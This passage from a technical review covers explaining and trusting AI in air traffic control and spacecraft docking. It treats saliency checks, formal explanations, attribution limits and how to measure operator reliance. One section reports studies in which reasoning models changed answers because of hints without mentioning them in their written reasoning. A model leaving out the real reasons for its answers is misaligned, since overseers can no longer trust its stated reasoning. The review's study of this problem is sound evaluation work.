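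Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air traffic service NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has trained a somewhat more realistic agent. *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with one or two aircraft in an artificial sector. For two aircraft, the agent takes in ten numbers, including each aircraft's distance from its route and the distance between the two. It turns aircraft in steps of 10 degrees, and the software merges repeated steps, so seven small turns become "turn right 70 degrees". The aircraft came closer together than the required 5 nautical miles in one of 100 test runs, compared with nine for an agent that chose directly from the full range of turns.

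Merging the steps produces instructions that a controller would recognise, but it does not explain them. The paper reports no explanation method and no evaluation by controllers. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study of the same agent, describes a hypothetical supervised trial and lists the agent's explanation methods as "under investigation". The candidates include analysing the parts of the reward, changing one aircraft's data to see how the agent responds, and watching for sudden drops in its expected future reward. According to the case study, the agent has already passed the project's version of the NATS basic training course. The published results cover only two other agents, Hawk and Falcon, so they do not support this claim.

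*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) reports how NATS instructors graded two agents, Hawk and Falcon, in 2025. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, while Falcon searches for the most efficient safe routes for all aircraft together. The instructors graded both agents unsatisfactory on safety. No aircraft came too close to each other, but the instructors expected every instruction to remain safe even if no other followed. Hawk was satisfactory in the other three areas after its developers revised it. Falcon, which the instructors graded only once, was satisfactory in one of those three.

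*Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports how controllers evaluated explanations for these two agents, thinking aloud as they watched simulated traffic. The display marked the aircraft that each agent treated as relevant to a decision and, for Falcon, showed the planned routes. The controllers noticed that Hawk had treated an aircraft as relevant although the one behind was gaining on it by only 12 knots, and concluded that Hawk was too cautious. In another case, they could not work out from the display why Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that could have returned to its own route. They found Falcon's full plans useful but harder to interpret.

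These findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not say how many controllers took part. Still, the display has an advantage over the bar charts because it matches how controllers think, which is about which aircraft matter rather than about coordinates or relative bearings. Engineers could build a similar display for the learned agent by treating all the data about one aircraft as a single input when they calculate Shapley values.

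### Vision networks

A camera image can have hundreds of thousands of pixels, so a list of scores would be useless to a person. Engineers instead show the scores as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that most influence the output. Simonyan and colleagues (2013) calculated the scores from the network's gradient, which measures how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. This takes a single backward pass through the network, but the maps are often noisy. Integrated gradients, a 2017 method that the Bluebird case study recommends, averages the gradient over many steps between a baseline input and the actual one.

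A slower alternative is to cover one patch of the image at a time and rerun the network for each. A 640 by 480 pixel image divided into 40 by 40 patches takes 192 runs. If the spacecraft's image software is a network, engineers could use this method to investigate the approach on which it reported 150 m instead of 100 m. They might find that covering the bright streak across the lens changes the reported distance a lot, while covering the target barely changes it.

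A map like this shows where the network is sensitive but not what it detects there. The streak might matter because it is bright or because it hides an edge of the target. Concept-based methods test such ideas. In TCAV, which Kim and colleagues published in 2018, engineers collect images with and without a concept, such as glare, and find the direction in which the network's internal values differ between the two groups. They then check whether a small shift in that direction raises or lowers the output for each image. If a shift towards "glare" raised the distance estimate in 90 of 100 images, they would have good reason to suspect that the network overestimates distance when the camera faces the sun.

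TCAV works only for concepts that someone thought to test. More recently, researchers have trained sparse autoencoders, which are networks that find recurring patterns in another network's internal values without being given any concepts. A person then has to work out what each pattern means, which can take a long time.

### Language models

A language model can explain its own output, either before it answers or when asked afterwards. This takes almost no extra work, and the explanation can address any question. But the model produces its rationale in the same way as the rest of its text, so a convincing rationale doesn't prove that the model chose its answer for that reason.

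For a rover drive, engineers can partly avoid this problem by asking for reasons they can check. If the model writes that a waypoint avoids a slope of more than 15 degrees, they can measure the slope on their map. This tells them whether the waypoint is a good choice, even if the model picked it for another reason.

Fouilhé and colleagues give the language model a smaller role. It translates the user's question into a formal one, a solver finds the conflicting goals, and the model puts the result into ordinary language. It also suggests questions, because people in a pilot study struggled to think of their own. The researchers chose this design partly because they consider language models unreliable at complex planning. The design would be useful even with a better model, since the solver's result can be checked. Its weak point is the translation, because if the model mistranslates the question,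 the solver will correctly answer a different question from the one the user asked.

### Whether to use an interpretable model instead

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that developers should use interpretable models, which people can follow directly, for high-stakes decisions rather than rely on explanations added afterwards. Her main argument is that an added explanation cannot be completely faithful to the original model, because one that matched it everywhere would make the original unnecessary. If the explanations are right 90 percent of the time, users cannot tell which 10 percent are wrong.

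Rudin also disputes the common belief that interpretable models are less accurate. She argues that for data with a modest number of meaningful inputs, careful work usually produces a simple model that performs about as well. In her best-known example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and previous offences was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

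The main reply is that this does not hold for every task. Individual pixels mean little, and nobody has written a short list of rules that measures distance from a photograph as well as a neural network can. Rudin partly accepts this, and has helped develop image networks that explain their output by comparing parts of an image with known examples. Decision trees can also be too large for a person to follow. VIPER produced one that played the video game Pong perfectly but had several hundred nodes.

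Project Bluebird gives some support to Rudin's side, since the agent with the best grades follows written rules. But the instructors did not grade the learned agent, so there is no direct comparison, and Hawk still failed on safety. The project is also developing Mallard, an agent that records the source of each part of its plan and the strategies it tried. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) presents this as a way to build transparency into the design.

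Rudin's argument about faithfulness is strongest against surrogate models such as distilled trees, which can disagree with the original model. It is weaker against counterfactuals, which come from running the controller itself. When engineers correct a distance reading and rerun the controller, the result is accurate for that input, but they can infer little from it about other inputs.

For the docking spacecraft, the team can choose differently for each component. The controller works from a few physical quantities, so engineers could probably replace it with a short braking formula and lose little performance, though they would still have to check the formula against the speed limit. The image software is much harder to replace, so the team would still need added explanations for it. It is also the component most likely to mislead them, since it caused both the glare failure and the false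 reading that led to the retreat.

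## Testing whether an explanation is true to the system

The docking team cannot judge an explanation of its image software by how sensible it looks. After the glare failure, a saliency map that highlights the streak of sunlight will seem right to everyone because they already blame the sun. EASA leaves open how a developer could demonstrate that an explanation is valid, but researchers have developed several tests that would help. It makes sense to start with the test that is easiest to run, because a method that fails it is not worth testing in the simulator.

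### Randomising the weights

To test a saliency map, engineers can replace the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) with random values and recompute the map for the same image. The randomised network can no longer measure distance, so a map that explained the trained network should change completely.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) randomised more and more layers of image classifiers, starting from the output and working backwards. Plain gradient maps changed, as did maps from Grad-CAM, which scores broad regions of the image using values from late in the network. Guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers they randomised. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects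 without any training.

They also shuffled the labels on the training images and trained new networks to reproduce the shuffled labels with more than 95 percent accuracy. Such a network has memorised its training images and does no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it.

Integrated gradients was harder to judge because the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several layers had been randomised, even though the positive and negative scores were thoroughly scrambled. The method multiplies the gradient by the difference between the image and a baseline, so features of the image remain visible in the map. Someone comparing the maps by eye could easily conclude that little had changed, so engineers should compare the signed scores numerically, for example with a rank correlation.

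If the map changes when the weights are randomised, the explanation depends on the weights, but it may depend on them in the wrong way. For example, a method that highlighted the least important pixels would also pass. Developers sometimes conclude more than this test shows. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) measured a low similarity between the maps before and after randomisation, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees".

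Failing the test is also weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the images. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed. Docking images are probably a poor choice for this test, because a spacecraft against a black sky leaves little else to highlight. Random noise in the maps can also distort the comparison, so in 2024 Hedström and colleagues proposed a version of the test that averages the maps over many slightly altered copies of the image.

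### Altering the inputs

Changing the pixels that an explanation ranks as important should change the system's output. Engineers might cover the top 10 percent of pixels in a docking image and find that the reported distance changes by 40 m. They then cover a random 10 percent for comparison. If that changes the distance by only 3 m, the top-ranked pixels do matter to the output.

Another test is to keep the pixels an explanation marks as important and change the rest. The output should stay the same. *VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied this test to Anchors, a popular method that selects image patches that should nearly always be enough to determine the output. It kept those patches and filled the background from other images. With 10 different backgrounds per explanation, the output stayed the same every time for 85 of 100 explanations of handwritten digits. Testing with only 10 backgrounds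 greatly overstated the explanations' reliability, because with 1,000 backgrounds the number fell to 37 for digits and was only 15 for road signs.

These tests can mislead because they create unrealistic inputs. A grey square over part of a spacecraft is unlike anything in the training images, so the network may respond to the square itself. A large change in the output might then show only that the network handles strange images badly.

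Hooker and colleagues addressed this in 2019 by removing the important pixels from the training images as well and retraining the network. Several widely used methods chose pixels no better than random selection. But retraining produces a different network from the one the docking team will fly and needs to know about. Newer benchmarks avoid full retraining. Rong and colleagues (2022) fill the gaps with values blended from neighbouring pixels, and Zheng and colleagues (2024) briefly train the network on randomly masked images so that gaps become familiar. Both are compromises, because blended pixels can still reveal the shape of the gap and even brief training changes the weights.

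### Changing the simulated scene

A team with a simulator can avoid the problem by changing the scene and rendering a new image. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) did this with networks that play video games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Saliency maps highlighted a gap in the wall, which fitted a popular belief that such networks learn to aim at gaps. If aiming at gaps explained the highlight, the highlight should follow the gap when the gap moves. When the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the highlight became weaker on the left and stronger on the right, so its strength depended heavily on where the gap was.

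In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps highlighted the score display almost constantly. When the researchers altered the displayed score in four ways, the network played worse by different amounts, but the maps stayed much the same. The correlation between the change in the map and the change in the network's results was between 0.04 and 0.27, so the maps were almost useless for predicting how the network would react. Measurements also showed no consistent relationship between how close enemies were to the player and how strongly the maps highlighted them, although closer enemies had seemed more highlighted. Moving the enemies had almost no effect on the highlighting.

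Few researchers had made such checks. Atrey and colleagues collected 46 claims that relied on saliency maps to explain game-playing networks, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

The docking team could render one approach with the sun at a dozen angles, changing no other setting. If the distance error appears and disappears with the streak of glare, the test supports the glare explanation. But moving the sun also moves the shadows on the target, and these could be causing the error instead. To separate the two causes, the team can render the new shadows without the streak, even though this could never happen in space. The result applies only to the scenes tested, and only if the simulated glare resembles what the real lens produces.

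The same approach would help with the air traffic agent whose bar charts gave high scores to a no-fly zone that never moved. Researchers could move the zone and see whether the aircraft avoids it.

### Checking a surrogate near the safety limit

A surrogate needs a further check because it can disagree with the controller. Suppose engineers distil the docking controller into a decision tree and compare the two in 10,000 simulated states. They choose the same action in 98 percent of them. The engineers then count separately the states in which the craft is close to its speed limit:

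| States | Number | Disagreements | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the speed limit | 500 | 150 | 70% |
| All others | 9,500 | 50 | 99.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 98% |

The overall figure is high because only 5 percent of the states are near the limit, but those are the states in which a wrong action breaks the limit. The direction of the errors also matters. If the tree predicts braking and the controller does not brake in 120 of the 150 disagreements, anyone reading the tree will wrongly believe that the controller brakes in those 120 states, almost a quarter of those near the limit.

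Engineers should decide which states are critical before the comparison, then generate many of them. With 500 critical states, the 70 percent is accurate to within about 4 percentage points. If they had only 20 and the tree matched in 14, the true figure could be from about 46 to 88 percent.

Even perfect agreement would show only that the two models give the same outputs. Distance and closing speed usually fall together during an approach, so the tree might use distance where the controller uses closing speed. The engineers would discover this only by testing states that break the usual pattern, such as a craft that is close but still approaching fast.

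### Explanations that come with a proof

All of these tests use samples, and an untested input could always contradict the result. A formal explanation removes this doubt within stated bounds. It is a set of inputs such that, if they keep their actual values, the output provably stays the same whatever the other inputs do within those bounds. For a numerical output, "the same" means within a chosen tolerance. If A is the set of inputs in the explanation, ε is the bound on changes to the others and δ is the tolerance, then for every altered input x′ that matches x on A:

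|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for all i outside A ⇒ |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ δ

VeriX builds such a set by testing the inputs one at a time with a solver, which is software that searches for a proof or a counterexample. For each input, the solver checks whether that input and all those already freed can vary together within the bounds without moving the output beyond the tolerance. If they can, VeriX frees the input. If the solver finds a counterexample, VeriX keeps the input in the explanation and saves the counterexample as a counterfactual.

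For example, suppose the docking controller brakes at 60 percent and engineers allow each input to vary by 5 percent. They accept a change of up to 3 points in the braking. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the effects of the inputs add up:

| Input on trial | Largest possible change in braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways speed | 2 points | Freed |
| Vertical speed | 2 + 2 = 4 points | Kept |
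| Closing speed | 2 + 8 = 10 points | Kept |
| Distance | 2 + 10 = 12 points | Kept |

The explanation consists of vertical speed, closing speed and distance. If VeriX had started with vertical speed, it would have freed that input and kept sideways speed instead. Both explanations are correct, and no input could be removed from either. But an operator who saw only one would wrongly conclude that vertical speed mattered and sideways speed did not, or the reverse. VeriX starts with the inputs to which the output is least sensitive, because this usually gives smaller explanations.

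Wu and colleagues applied VeriX to a network for aircraft taxiing. The network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline using a wing camera image reduced to 27 by 54 pixels. As expected, the explanations included pixels along the centreline and a more distant line. They also included bare pavement at the bottom of the image, because a line appearing there would change the estimate. Someone judging a saliency map by eye might have counted the highlighted pavement as an error.

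An explanation took an average of 115 seconds for the smallest of three networks, 387 seconds for a larger one and 8,815 seconds (almost two and a half hours) for a convolutional network, the type most common in image software. Wu and colleagues show the taxiing explanations as pictures but don't give their average size. In their other datasets, the average explanation contained 181 of 784 pixels for digits and 357 of 1,024 for road signs. Even 181 pixels are too many to read as a list of reasons, so a person still has to look at the picture and interpret it.

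The explanation also depends on the bounds. If they are too wide, almost every pixel has to stay fixed, and if they are too narrow, the output cannot change at all and the explanation is empty. The taxiing pictures used a bound of 5 percent per pixel, which might cover a slight change in brightness but would not cover sun glare. The proof also does not show that the network's estimate is right, since VeriX explains wrong outputs in the same way.

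Later methods are much faster. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced VeriX+, which tests pixels in batches and in a better order. On a convolutional network for road signs, it cut the average time from 1,898 to 251 seconds and the explanation size from 569 to 356 pixels. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) merges similar neurons into a smaller network whose range of outputs always contains the original's, so a proof for the smaller network also holds for the original. The method restores detail only where a proof fails. This cut the time by 36 to 56 percent on three datasets.

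In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), whose team includes Airbus researchers, calculate an upper bound on each pixel's effect and use the sum of these bounds to free many pixels at once. The sum accounts for pixels that would not change the output individually but could change it together. For one road sign network, FAME needed 7.4 seconds and kept 322 pixels, while VeriX+ needed 185 seconds and kept 338. For another, FAME's explanations were slightly larger than those from VeriX+. Boumazouza and colleagues also warn against saving time by computing formal explanations on a surrogate, because the guarantee may not hold for the original model.

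The VeriX+ and FAME experiments used digits, road signs and small photographs of objects, so neither gives a newer result for taxiing. A 640 by 480 docking image has about 210 times as many pixels as the taxiing images, so engineers would probably have to group pixels into patches and accept a coarser explanation.

VeriX+ might also help detect unfamiliar inputs, because its explanations tend to be larger for images unlike those in training. In tests on a network trained to recognize digits, the explanation was larger for the unfamiliar image than for the familiar one in 98 percent of pairs when the unfamiliar images were road signs, and in 93 percent when they were photographs. But a road sign is very different from a digit, and glare on a familiar spacecraft would be harder to detect. The calculation is also too slow for a controller that acts once a second.

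### What an attribution cannot predict

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a large family of methods, using an attribution to predict how a model will respond to a changed input can be no better than guessing. People often use attributions this way. For example, if closing speed has a high positive score for braking, they expect the controller to brake harder when closing speed increases.

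The family consists of methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average baseline output. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

The theorem also needs two assumptions. First, the input can vary continuously around its actual value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models includes ones that behave in any of the ways being compared near the actual input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of ordinary size can satisfy this second assumption.

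Suppose a user looks only at the attribution and decides whether braking rises or falls with closing speed. Sensitivity is the lowest rate, over all the models in question, at which the user detects falling braking. Specificity is the lowest rate at which the user correctly recognises rising braking. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 50 percent on both detecting bad controllers and recognising good ones. A user who always detects at least 90 percent of the bad controllers will recognise at most 10 percent of the good ones in the worst case.

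The docking example shows why. Take the earlier baseline of 100 m and 0.10 m/s and compare two invented controllers at 100 m:

| Closing speed | Braking, controller A | Braking, controller B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m/s (baseline) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.37 m/s | 50% | 70% |
| 0.38 m/s (actual) | 60% | 60% |
| 0.39 m/s | 70% | 50% |

Closing speed again scores 60 and distance scores zero for both controllers, yet controller B eases off the brakes as the craft approaches its limit of 0.4 m/s. Both attributions are correct, but they measure the total difference from the baseline, while the user wants to know what happens near the actual speed.

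Such controllers might be a worst case that training rarely produces, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on trained networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could predict which direction the output would change, or whether it was sensitive to an input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing almost everywhere. Plain gradients and two similar methods did better on some of the tabular datasets, but no better than guessing on images. These results suggest that the problem is not limited to rare cases, although none of the networks controlled a vehicle.

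The theorem does not apply in some cases. If the model is linear, all of these methods recover its behaviour exactly. A gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes to the input, because it measures the model's behaviour only at that input. The theorem also does not apply to formal explanations, because each is a direct claim about a whole range of inputs and does not use scores.

The simplest way out is to run the model many times. Let ε be the smallest change in output that matters, δ the largest change in the input, and L the fastest rate at which the output can change with the input. After n runs at random points, the chance of detecting that an input matters is at least

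1 − (1 − 2ε ÷ (Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never raises a false alarm. With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs detect a sensitive input at least 92 percent of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, and ten inputs need roughly 20,000 runs. That would be no obstacle for a small docking controller, but it rules out testing every combination of pixels in an image.

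*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of a network's inputs by importance can be faithful, stable and complete when those inputs rise and fall together. For example, two networks can fly a docking approach equally well even though one relies more on distance and the other on closing speed. A faithful ranking would have to order these inputs differently for each network, while a stable ranking would have to keep the same order. A team could retrain the controller several times and report inputs as tied if their order keeps changing. Otherwise, an engineer might see the order change after a routine update and look for a fault that does not exist.

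### Whether written reasoning reflects the real reasons

Language models can write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two common ways this reasoning can be unfaithful. The model may give reasons that played no part in its answer, or leave out something that did.

Omissions are easier to test, because the experimenter can introduce something that changes the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which researchers suggested a wrong answer in the question or reordered the multiple-choice options. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning did not mention these changes. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tried this with models trained to reason at length. When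 a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 percent of the time.

The evaluation group METR argued later that year that such hints are too simple to show whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, since a model can use them without writing anything down. When METR made the hints complicated enough that the models had to work through them, the models almost always did so in their written reasoning. For a rover drive, this suggests that engineers can rely somewhat more on a long slope calculation than on a one-line reason for preferring the northern route.

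Other tests change the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes. Researchers can ask for the answer without any reasoning, insert an error into the reasoning, rephrase it, or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same after an error or filler, the written steps probably did not determine it. If rephrasing changes the answer, something other than the meaning of the text is affecting it. Results from these tests vary between models and tasks.

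*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a test closer to the simulator experiments. Researchers change the factors presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and check whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. Suppose a model writes that it chose the northern route because of a patch of sand to the south. Engineers remove the sand from the map and repeat the question several times, because the model's answers vary. The sand was not decisive if the model still chooses the northern route. If it switches, the stated reason was real, but the model may have left out others.

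The two models in Anthropic's experiment are old, so a mission team would have to repeat the tests on the model it plans to use. *Lie to Me* (2026), a study of openly available reasoning models, makes this easier because its test questions and faithfulness labels are public. The team should also decide which text to test, because operators may see only the final answer and a short justification, which can differ from the reasoning before it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning with the answer text in openly available models. If the ground software discards the reasoning, nobody can make that comparison after an unexpected drive.

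## Measuring whether operators rely on the system when they should

An operator can follow a wrong recommendation even when its explanation accurately reflects the system, so a mission team also has to measure the operator's behaviour. Lee and See's influential 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as behaviour. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. Operators may fly by hand even though they trust the docking controller, because engaging it takes too long. They may also let it fly despite distrusting it, because another alarm needs their attention.

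Lee and See describe three ways trust can fail to match a system's capabilities. Trust can be poorly calibrated, meaning that it is too high or too low overall. It can have poor resolution, meaning that it changes too little when capability changes. For example, a system might be right 99 percent of the time in shade and 60 percent in glare, while the operator's confidence drops only from 90 to 85 percent. Trust can also lack specificity, meaning that it isn't tied to a particular function or moment. The operators who stopped watching after 40 good approaches had this problem, because their trust did not fall when the sun moved in front of the camera.

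### What operators say

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. In one common version, people rate 12 statements, such as "The system is reliable", on a seven-point scale. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a 2025 validation of a 12-item scale for current AI systems and a three-item version short enough to use during a simulator run. Scores on both changed when researchers changed how trustworthy the system was, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on it.

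However, operators' intentions can differ from their actions. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites some research in which reported trust closely matched behaviour and other research in which it did not. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, add that a scale reduces trust to a single value, which may miss how trust varies with context and over time.

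Even frequent trust ratings can be hard to interpret. In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025), 204 students managed simulated air traffic with automation that missed 6 of 30 conflicts, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 every three minutes. For each point that a student's trust rose above their own average, they were 1.36 times more likely to resolve the next conflict that the automation missed. In the group's previous study, higher trust was associated with slower responses to such failures. A team that sees trust scores rise after a display change therefore can't tell from the scores alone whether its operators have become better or worse at catching errors.

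### What operators do

Simulator logs show how often operators follow the system, override it or check its output first. It helps to measure responses to warnings separately from responses when the system gives no warning. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports the percentage of times screeners agreed with the aid when it reported a target and the percentage when it reported none. An operator in the docking trial might obey every abort message and also assume that nothing is wrong whenever no message appears, which is dangerous if the image software fails without a warning.

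A follow rate doesn't show whether the operator followed the correct recommendations. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of a system that is right 66.7 percent of the time and people who follow it equally often. Their accuracy is 100 percent if they override only the wrong recommendations and 33.3 percent if they override only correct ones.

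Agreement can also be a coincidence, because the operator might have made the same choice without the system. To detect this, researchers record the person's own decision before showing the recommendation. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. They describe two measures that depend on it: how often people who were wrong switch to correct advice, and how often people who were right keep their decision against wrong advice. A drawback is that operators who have just worked out their own answer are probably more alert than they would be on a real approach.

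Counting how often operators check the system has a similar weakness, because an operator may open the camera image before every decision and never notice the glare. The team should measure whether operators check more often when the system is more likely to be wrong, and whether they act on what they see.

### When to follow a recommendation

The right decision depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Suppose that following a wrong recommendation costs 9 units, overriding a right one costs 1, and correct actions cost nothing. If p is the chance that the recommendation is right, the expected costs are

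- following: 9 × (1 − p)
- overriding: 1 × p

If following a wrong recommendation does nine times as much harm as overriding a correct one, and p is the probability that the recommendation is correct, then following it has the lower expected harm when 9 × (1 − p) < p, which means p > 0.9. An operator who thinks a recommendation is 80 percent likely to be right should therefore override it. In general, the threshold is the harm from following a wrong recommendation divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from overriding a correct one. If following a wrong recommendation could cause a collision 999 times as harmful as an unnecessary hold, the threshold rises to 0.999. The team should agree on the harm values before the trial, because anyone who sets them afterwards can make the same results look good or bad.

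An operator who overrides a wrong recommendation may still choose a wrong action. If that happens half the time and also carries a loss of 9, overriding avoids only half as much loss, and the threshold drops from 0.9 to about 0.82. The 0.9 threshold also applies only when the operator has to decide at once. If there is time for a check that always reveals the truth and adds a loss of 0.3, checking gives the lowest expected loss whenever p is between 0.3 and about 0.97.

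### A trial of 200 decisions

In a hypothetical simulator trial, a docking system recommends continuing the approach at 200 decision points. Each time, the operator either follows the recommendation or holds position. Continuing is correct at 180 of these points.

| Recommendation | Followed | Overrode | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 171 | 9 | 180 |
| Wrong | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Overreliance is 12 ÷ 20 = 60 percent, and underreliance is 9 ÷ 180 = 5 percent. If holding is the right action whenever continuing is wrong, the operator and system together are right in 171 + 8 = 179 cases, or 89.5 percent. The system alone would be right in 90 percent, so the operator seems to reduce accuracy slightly.

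Weighting the mistakes by their consequences reverses the conclusion. The operator's mistakes total 12 × 9 + 9 × 1 = 117 units, while following every recommendation would total 20 × 9 = 180. The operator's overrides prevented eight mistakes of weight 9 and caused nine of weight 1, which lowered the total by 63. If half of the eight justified overrides had led to another wrong action, the total would have been 153, still less than 180.

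The same correction applies to published experiments. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode correct AI advice in 20.8 percent of trials and incorrect advice in 9.7 percent. The paper concludes that an override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. But if following incorrect advice does nine times as much harm as overriding correct advice, those overrides would have prevented about 87 units of harm per 100 decisions and caused about 21, provided that each override of incorrect advice led to the right action.

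A user and a decision aid can also perform worse together than either would alone. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, consider a user who is right 60 percent of the time and an aid that is right 70 percent of the time. The user accepts half of the advice at random. Rejecting the other half leaves so little time that the user's accuracy on those cases falls to 40 percent, and joint accuracy is only 55 percent. If the user instead accepts 70 percent of the good advice and 30 percent of the bad, joint accuracy rises to about 66 percent, still below that of the aid alone.

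To calculate any of these figures, someone must decide which recommendations were right. In a docking simulator, engineers can replay each decision both ways and compare the outcomes. In air traffic control, experts have to judge, and they do not always agree. When at least seven NATS instructors independently graded each of 19 simulated runs, Carvell and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.59 between instructors, where 1 would be perfect agreement. These judgments matter a lot when there are few errors. If a second expert decided that 5 of the 12 wrong recommendations the operator followed were acceptable, overreliance would fall from 60 to 47 percent.

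### Separating two kinds of loss

Overreliance rates also count mistakes against operators that they could not have foreseen. Some wrong recommendations look exactly like right ones, and following them was reasonable. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly.

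They define the reliance level as the share of decisions in which a person follows the AI, counting only cases where the person's own choice differs from the AI's. In the docking trial the operator's alternative is always to hold, so all 200 decisions count and the reliance level is 183 ÷ 200 = 91.5 percent. Suppose the operator could have judged the recommendations by the glare in the camera image:

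| Glare | Right | Wrong | Chance of being right | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 | 8 | 20% | Override |
| Mild | 6 | 8 | 43% | Override |
| None | 172 | 4 | 98% | Follow |

The method compares four losses. An operator who ignored the details of individual cases could do no better than always follow or always hold, and here either policy gives a loss of 180. The ideal decision-maker overrides all 24 recommendations made in glare, which gives a loss of 8 from unnecessary holds and 36 from the four errors without glare, or 44 in total. An ideal decision-maker limited to 17 overrides, the number the operator made, overrides all ten cases of strong glare and seven of the mild ones, for an expected loss of 77. The operator's actual loss was 117.

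The gap between 44 and 77 is the reliance loss, which comes from overriding too rarely. The gap between 77 and 117 is the discrimination loss, which comes from overriding the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide each by the most that good judgement could save, here 180 − 44 = 136:

- reliance loss: (77 − 44) ÷ 136 = 24 percent
- discrimination loss: (117 − 77) ÷ 136 = 29 percent

The two losses have different remedies. Operators who override too rarely may need to know how often the system fails, while those who override the wrong cases need help recognising glare. Even the ideal decision-maker follows 4 of the 20 wrong recommendations, so 20 of the operator's 60 percentage points of overreliance were unavoidable with this information.

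Guo and colleagues used the method to reanalyse a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with AI advice. Explanations had not improved the results, and Bansal's team suspected overreliance. The reanalysis confirmed that participants followed the AI too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker gained almost nothing from their input. A team can calculate this possible gain before a trial and avoid testing human-AI teamwork where it could not help.

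The result depends on how analysts describe the available information. If they treat every case as unique, the ideal decision-maker in effect knows all the answers, and the losses look too large. If they sort cases into broad groups, as in the glare table, they may leave out clues that a good operator would notice. Guo and colleagues calculate the result both ways to get upper and lower bounds. The method also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's, so it doesn't fit an operator who responds to a recommendation to brake at 60 percent by braking at 40 percent.

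### How UK air traffic controllers judge their tools

Most of this evidence comes from people without relevant expertise. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay participants. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, instead studied professionals at work for Project Bluebird. They observed controllers in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also recorded discussions, averaging an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a national training college, and analysed the transcripts for recurring themes.

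One controller described a tool that displayed many possible conflicts for an aircraft about to climb, at least half of them false, so controllers had to learn which alerts to dismiss. Another said that 90 percent of a tool's output was "spot on" but that certain situations called for caution, because "I've been caught out here before." Controllers also learn from colleagues on their watch, the group that works the same shifts, and different watches use the same tools differently.

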